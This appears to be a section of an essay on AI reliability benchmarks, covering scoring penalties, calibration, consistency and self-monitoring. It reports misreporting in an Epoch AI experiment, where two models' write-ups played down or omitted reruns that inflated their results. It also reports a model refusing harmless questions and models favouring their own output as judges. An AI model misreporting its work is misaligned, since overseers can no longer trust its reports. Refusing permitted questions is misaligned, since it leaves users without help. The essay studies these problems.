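A model's best choice between guessing and declining depends on the scoring rule. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points, a model with probability p of being right can expect

score from answering = p − (1 − p) × L.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point and declining to answer scores 0. If wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, so guessing always beats declining. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2. For a penalty of L points, the expected score is zero when the chance of being right is p = L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 3, answering beats declining only if the chance of being right is above 75%.

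The table applies this rule to models X and Y from the start of the section, assuming they answer only when their stated confidence is above the break-even point.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only above | Guess with a 20% chance | Model X, per question | Model Y, per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
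| 9 | 90% | −7.0 | 0 | 0 |

At a penalty of 3, Y does worse than X despite its perfect discrimination. Both of Y's confidence levels are above the 75% threshold, so it answers everything, while X, whose confidence is always 70%, declines everything. If Y's confidence were also calibrated, it would answer only the questions it gets right and score 0.7 at every penalty. Discrimination makes good decisions possible, but a model that compares its confidence with a fixed threshold also needs calibration.

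*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common benchmarks encourage models to make things up. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still score that answer below a fair response that contains some made-up content. Developers who choose training methods by these scores will tend to prefer models that guess.

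Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties for errors to existing benchmarks and stating them in each question, so that a model can take them into account. (Their 2025 paper pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the later version published in *Nature*.) The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows that similar accuracy can hide a large difference in errors. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, whereas GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. When the questions stated how errors would count, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

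The 2026 paper also tests a method for reducing errors on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. A model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. Under ordinary scoring, the method reduced both errors and accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, a version of the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero, where it chose the better of the two answers instead of declining.

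This experiment shows that a scoring rule can change which system looks better. It doesn't test whether developers would build different models if the major benchmarks changed their rules, although that seems likely wherever scores influence their choices. The method also relies on consistency, so it can't catch an error that a model makes both times.

Stating the penalty was not enough to produce good decisions either. Without the agreement check, all four models declined more often as the penalty rose, but still answered far too many questions. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than they would have scored by declining every question.

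## Do benchmarks measure what reliability depends on?

Knowing when to decline is only part of reliability. A model may answer a question correctly today and wrongly tomorrow, or fail when someone rewords it, and some of its mistakes will do far more damage than others. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide the reliability of agents into four parts, drawing on how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and cars:

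- *Consistency* is getting the same result when the agent repeats a task under the same conditions.
- *Robustness* is coping with changes that shouldn't matter, such as different wording, a tool that briefly fails or dates in another format.
- *Predictability* is the degree to which the agent's confidence shows when it will fail.
- *Safety*, in their narrow sense, is avoiding serious damage when something does go wrong.

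A success rate alone can hide all four. An airline's AI agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five treats customers with identical requests differently. Two file-management agents may each complete 80% of their tasks, but one may fail by misnaming folders and the other by permanently deleting documents.

Rabanser and colleagues try to measure these properties separately from ability. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of repeated runs, its outcome consistency on that task is

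(2p − 1)².

This measure is 1 if the agent always succeeds and also if it always fails, because users can plan around a failure that happens every time. It is 0.04 if the agent succeeds three times out of five. The measure can therefore fall as an agent improves. If an agent goes from always failing a task to succeeding four times out of five, its score drops from 1 to 0.36, although most users would prefer the new version.

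The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of the violations. A minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1, so 40 minor violations in 1,000 tasks give the same score, 0.99, as 10 severe ones. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score so that good results elsewhere don't hide rare disasters, but averaging within the safety score can hide them too.

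### Repeating tasks and rewording them

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. The researchers used 26 τ-bench tasks with verified answer keys. Each agent did every task five times. It also did reworded versions, with typos and abbreviations, and versions in which tools failed or returned data in a different format. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

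Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their confidence came closer to their success rate. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse for some of the newest models. No model was very consistent, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

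The slow rise in the overall score is weaker evidence than it looks. A third of that score is consistency, and most of the consistency part measures whether an agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time. An agent can lose points for reaching the right refund by a different route. It can also lose points by moving from certain failure to frequent success, as in the example above. The GAIA result for discrimination is more informative, because it means that newer models got more tasks right without getting better at telling which ones those were. (These results come from the conference version of the paper, which corrects a mistake in an earlier preprint's consistency calculation.)

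Measures of monitoring also need accurate answer keys. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, and predictability improved for almost every agent when Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out. An agent that confidently completes a task will look overconfident if the key is wrong. Keys for question-answering benchmarks can be wrong too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or unphysical reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. A model that answered all 99 correctly with 95% confidence would get credit for at most 84% of them, and would seem overconfident by at least 11 percentage points.

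### Getting easy questions right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill.

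Eighteen models answered every question six times. From these attempts, Kelly and colleagues estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each. One wrong answer in the six attempts at a question cuts the family's score to a third, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four attempts avoid it.

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question | 16 attempts across a family |
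|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on one attempt, but averaged 86% when all 16 attempts had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5's score is lower partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions. Without those refusals, it would have scored about 67%.

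The cause of the drop differs between models. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance on each attempt, it would get all 16 right 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions it got wrong almost every time. Repeating a question barely affected its score, so its remaining weakness is that it can solve one version of a problem and fail another. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from those it sometimes got wrong.

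These figures don't estimate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier group got it wrong at least once. The figures also don't show that people would do better on the stricter test. People answered only the original questions, once each and without tools, and got 90.8% right. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance on each of four variants would get all four right about 68% of the time.

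The results show that people can't easily foresee these failures. Models did no better on questions that all four human testers solved (89%) than on those that only three solved (93%). Across 19 kinds of task, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). Counting objects and reading text in pictures, for example, were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. Asking a second model for confirmation doesn't reliably catch these failures either, because models often failed on the same variant. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question.

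Better monitoring would probably fix only some of these mistakes. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, and a model that misreads an image may misread it again when it checks its answer. More reasoning also did little to prevent these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its 16-attempt score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

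Other mistakes were easier to catch. Kelly and colleagues identified 132 cases, mostly from small models, in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result but then gave a different final answer, so comparing the two would have exposed the error.

Anthropic's models expressed doubt in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Although the benchmark was built to measure reliability, nobody labelled the correct responses for doubt, so the higher figure could reflect either better monitoring or simply more hedging.

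### Failures that the user never hears about

Detecting a problem is of little use to other people if the model doesn't report it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a case from the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new way of training language models. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

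Both models' write-ups overstated the results. The models had repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measurements, while GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also made old ideas look new. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, and they don't claim to know whether the models were cheating or confused.

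Two models on one task can't show how common this is, but another set of AI-written research had similar faults. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that researchers assessed 135 papers by nine agents and found integrity defects in 114 of them.

In Epoch's case, signs of monitoring in the transcripts didn't help anyone who read only the write-ups. Users need a warning when a result is doubtful, and an ordinary success rate doesn't measure whether they get one.

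Suppose two models each fail 200 of 1,000 tasks. One never flags an answer as doubtful, while the other flags 150 of its failures. A benchmark that counts only successes scores both models at 80%.

| | Silent model | Flagging model, no false flags | Flagging model, 50 false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Answers flagged | 0 | 150 | 200 |
| Wrong answers left unflagged | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 50 of 850 (5.9%) | 50 of 800 (6.3%) |

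Someone who checks only the flagged answers will miss 50 errors. A reviewer checking the silent model's answers at random would have to check about 750 to leave only 50 errors, compared with 200 for the flagging model, including 50 false flags. This reduction in checking depends on how accurately the flags identify wrong answers. A model that flagged 750 answers at random would also catch about 150 failures, but 20% of the answers it left unflagged would still be wrong.

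### What checking does over many steps

Flagging errors doesn't change the number of failures until someone acts on the flags. If a solver can fix its mistakes as it works, monitoring can also affect whether it succeeds.

Suppose that a solver gets each step wrong with probability e and checks the step immediately. The check detects and repairs an error with probability d, and spoils a correct step with probability f. A step can end up right because the solver got it right and the check left it alone, which has probability (1 − e)(1 − f), or because the check repaired an error, which has probability ed. The total is

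(1 − e)(1 − f) + ed = 1 − e(1 − d) − (1 − e)f.

The two subtracted terms are the errors that get through and the correct steps that the check spoils. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all n steps right is

success = (1 − e(1 − d) − (1 − e)f)ⁿ.

If the solver doesn't check its steps, d and f are both zero and this becomes the earlier formula, pⁿ. The table gives the chance of success over 100 steps when the solver gets 1% of steps wrong.

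| Share of errors repaired (d) | No correct steps spoiled | 0.1% spoiled | 1% spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 33% | 13% |
| 50% | 61% | 55% | 22% |
| 80% | 82% | 74% | 30% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A check that repairs 80% of errors raises success from 37% to 82%, as much as cutting the solver's error rate to a fifth would. But if the check also spoils 1% of correct steps, success falls to 30%, which is worse than not checking. Even a check that repairs 99% of errors only gets success back to 37% if it spoils correct steps at that rate.

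Checking helps only if it repairs more errors than it introduces. This requires ed > (1 − e)f, where e is the error rate per step, d is the share of errors repaired and f is the share of correct steps spoiled. As with reviews of whole answers, a more accurate solver therefore needs a check that spoils fewer correct steps. If the check repairs 80% of errors, it must spoil fewer than about one correct step in 124 when the error rate is 1%, and fewer than about one in 1,250 when the error rate is 0.1%.

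The formula simplifies a good deal. It treats every unrepaired error as fatal, although agents sometimes recover from one much later. It also assumes that every error is equally likely to be detected, but a model probably has the most trouble noticing the errors it makes every time. Some errors can't be repaired at all. Fan and colleagues contrast mathematics, where a solver can usually go back, with actions such as sending a mistaken email or deleting an essential file. A check on such actions helps only if it comes before them.

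### Are tests of monitoring missing?

The argument that benchmarks and reliability don't match has three premises:

1. Benchmarks mostly score whether a model solves a problem.
2. Reliability also requires monitoring.
3. Scores for solving problems don't stand in for scores for monitoring.

If all three are true, a model's benchmark results leave out something that its reliability depends on.

The first premise holds for the best-known scores. Popular benchmarks rarely give credit for "I don't know". Fan and colleagues note that GAIA and τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, report only whether the agent completed the whole task.

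ProcessBench and its successors do test error detection, and models are getting better at it quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested whether models could find errors in economics papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found about five in six, and in July one found 99%.

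The 99% figure is for papers with a single error. Models found a smaller share of the errors when a paper had several, and their confidence was too poorly calibrated to show which papers needed no human review. Finding errors in someone else's paper is also different from knowing which of one's own answers are wrong. The first premise therefore holds if it means that the usual headline scores leave out monitoring, but not that nobody measures it.

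### When something else can do the checking

The second premise is too strong if it means that the model itself must do the monitoring. A pocket calculator is reliable without monitoring itself, and the definitions of consistency and robustness don't require self-monitoring. People can also sometimes predict a model's failures without asking it, and the statistical predictors that Zhou and colleagues trained did this fairly well on familiar kinds of task.

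Mathematics is the clearest counterexample. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, rejects any proof with an invalid step. Kelly and colleagues cite a Lean proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 as an example of what AI can now do. When a program can reject every faulty proof and accept every sound one, a model's poor judgement of its own work wastes time but doesn't let errors through. Tests also catch errors in software, but less completely.

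Such a checker needs a precise statement of what counts as correct, which much useful work lacks. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether the statement captures the intended question. In Epoch's experiment, a program could measure each trained model's score, but nobody could tell from the score alone that the best one came from a lucky rerun. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly criticizes tests of AI research agents as limited to narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. Benchmark makers who choose tasks because a program can mark them will tend to choose those where a model least needs to monitor itself.

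Another objection is that there is little good evidence that more self-monitoring makes models succeed more often. Successful traces contain more checking, but that could be because the problems were easier. Reviewing an answer also sometimes does more harm than good. The formula gives one reason to expect mixed results, since extra checking also creates more chances to spoil correct work.

That is a good objection to training models simply to check more. It is a weaker objection to the second premise, because monitoring can make a model more reliable without making it more successful. The model that flags errors completes exactly as many tasks as the one that doesn't, but leaves a quarter as many errors unmarked. Reliability requires that something catch most of the errors that matter, without too many false alarms, before anyone relies on the result, and the model has to do this itself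 when no outside checker can.

### Can a solving score stand in for monitoring?

Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately from accuracy because, of two equally accurate models, one may fail on the same tasks each time while the other fails unpredictably. They consider the objection that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent and could state 100% confidence every time, but reply that current agents are far from perfect.

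Accuracy is a better substitute for consistency, though, than that reply suggests. On Humanity's First Exam, ranking the 18 models by one-attempt accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by success on all 16 attempts, with only two pairs of neighbouring models changing places. The stricter score shows how large the differences become when every attempt must succeed, but it adds little information about which model is better. Rabanser and colleagues find a weaker connection partly because their measure counts repeated failure as consistent.

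Accuracy is a much poorer measure of monitoring. In Cacioli's fairly imprecise measurements, it only weakly predicted how selectively models withdrew wrong answers. Training can also improve a model's judgement of steps far more than its ability to solve problems. The GAIA results support the same conclusion. The third premise is less certain for finding errors in other people's work, because larger and stronger models usually do this better, with some clear exceptions.

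Long tasks reward self-correction, because an agent that never noticed its mistakes would seldom finish one. But the completion rate doesn't show whether an agent succeeded by correcting its mistakes or by making few. The difference matters when mistakes can't be undone. By the formula, an agent that gets 1% of steps wrong and usually repairs 80% of its errors would complete 82% of 100-step tasks, but only 37% if it couldn't repair any. The completion rate also doesn't show whether an agent reported its failures.

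Long tasks are also hard to score. METR (2026), an organisation that tests models on long software tasks, reported that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on scoring decisions. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities it tests are getting harder to measure.

High benchmark scores don't guarantee good work in a job either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that score highest on its capabilities index. This is evidence that benchmark results overstate readiness for at least one workplace, but the models could have fallen short for reasons other than poor self-monitoring.

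Much of the evidence for the third premise comes from older models, which is a reason for caution. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classified 44% of the findings as expired, meaning that at most a fifth of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened. One of the expired findings was that models abandon correct answers when challenged, so results from 2023 about self-correction may not hold for current models. But models had become more likely to favour their own output when acting as judges, and a model with that bias is poorly suited to checking its own work.
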